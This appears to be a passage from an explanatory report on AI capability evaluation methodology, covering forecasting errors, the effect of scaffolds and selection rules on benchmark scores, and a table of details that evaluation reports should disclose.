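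Forecasts across model generations have tended to be too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed that trend. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

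The assumed scaffold can matter just as much. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores in January 2026 would reach 54% with their simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. They warned that both figures might be too low because their method didn't account for the growing use of computing power at test time.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can only judge a result if they know how the testers obtained it. Each item in this table supports a particular claim, which nobody can check if the item is missing:

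| What to disclose | Claim that is otherwise uncheckable |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning setting | Two scores come from the same model |
| Scaffold code, prompts and version | The scaffold contains no hints about the test problems, and others can reproduce the score |
| Tools, including web search and other models | The model found the proof without looking it up or getting it from another model |
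| Limits on tokens, turns, time and money | A failure wasn't just the result of a small budget |
| Number of attempts per problem | The score is a single-attempt success rate, not coverage |
| Rule for selecting the returned proof | The system picked the correct proof without seeing the answer |
| Human hints, corrections and editing | The system worked alone |
| Failed and abandoned runs | The success rate and the cost per proof are accurate |
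| Plain-model score on the same problems | The scaffold improved the result |

A model's name and a scaffold's name aren't enough to identify a system. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found three entries from different dates on a software leaderboard that all listed EPAM's AI/Run scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 issues. The paper attributes the rise to changes in the scaffold. But Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so some of the improvement may have come from the model.

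A score also depends on the rule for selecting which submission or scaffold counts, which is easy to overlook. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each score 100% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, if someone chose the best scaffold for each task, which requires knowing the results. That score is still relevant to safety when an attacker can try several scaffolds and see which one works.

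Readers can't calculate a success rate when a developer doesn't report failed attempts, as with the ten results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August. Token and time limits matter most when a system fails, and AISI notes that developers still don't report these limits consistently.

Without the plain-model score, readers may credit a model with gains that came from its scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models built scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people believe and intend. GPT-5.4-mini outscored the larger GPT-5.4, run without a scaffold, when it used many of these scaffolds. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that the smaller model was better. Running the plain model also usually costs little, as it did in First Proof's tests.
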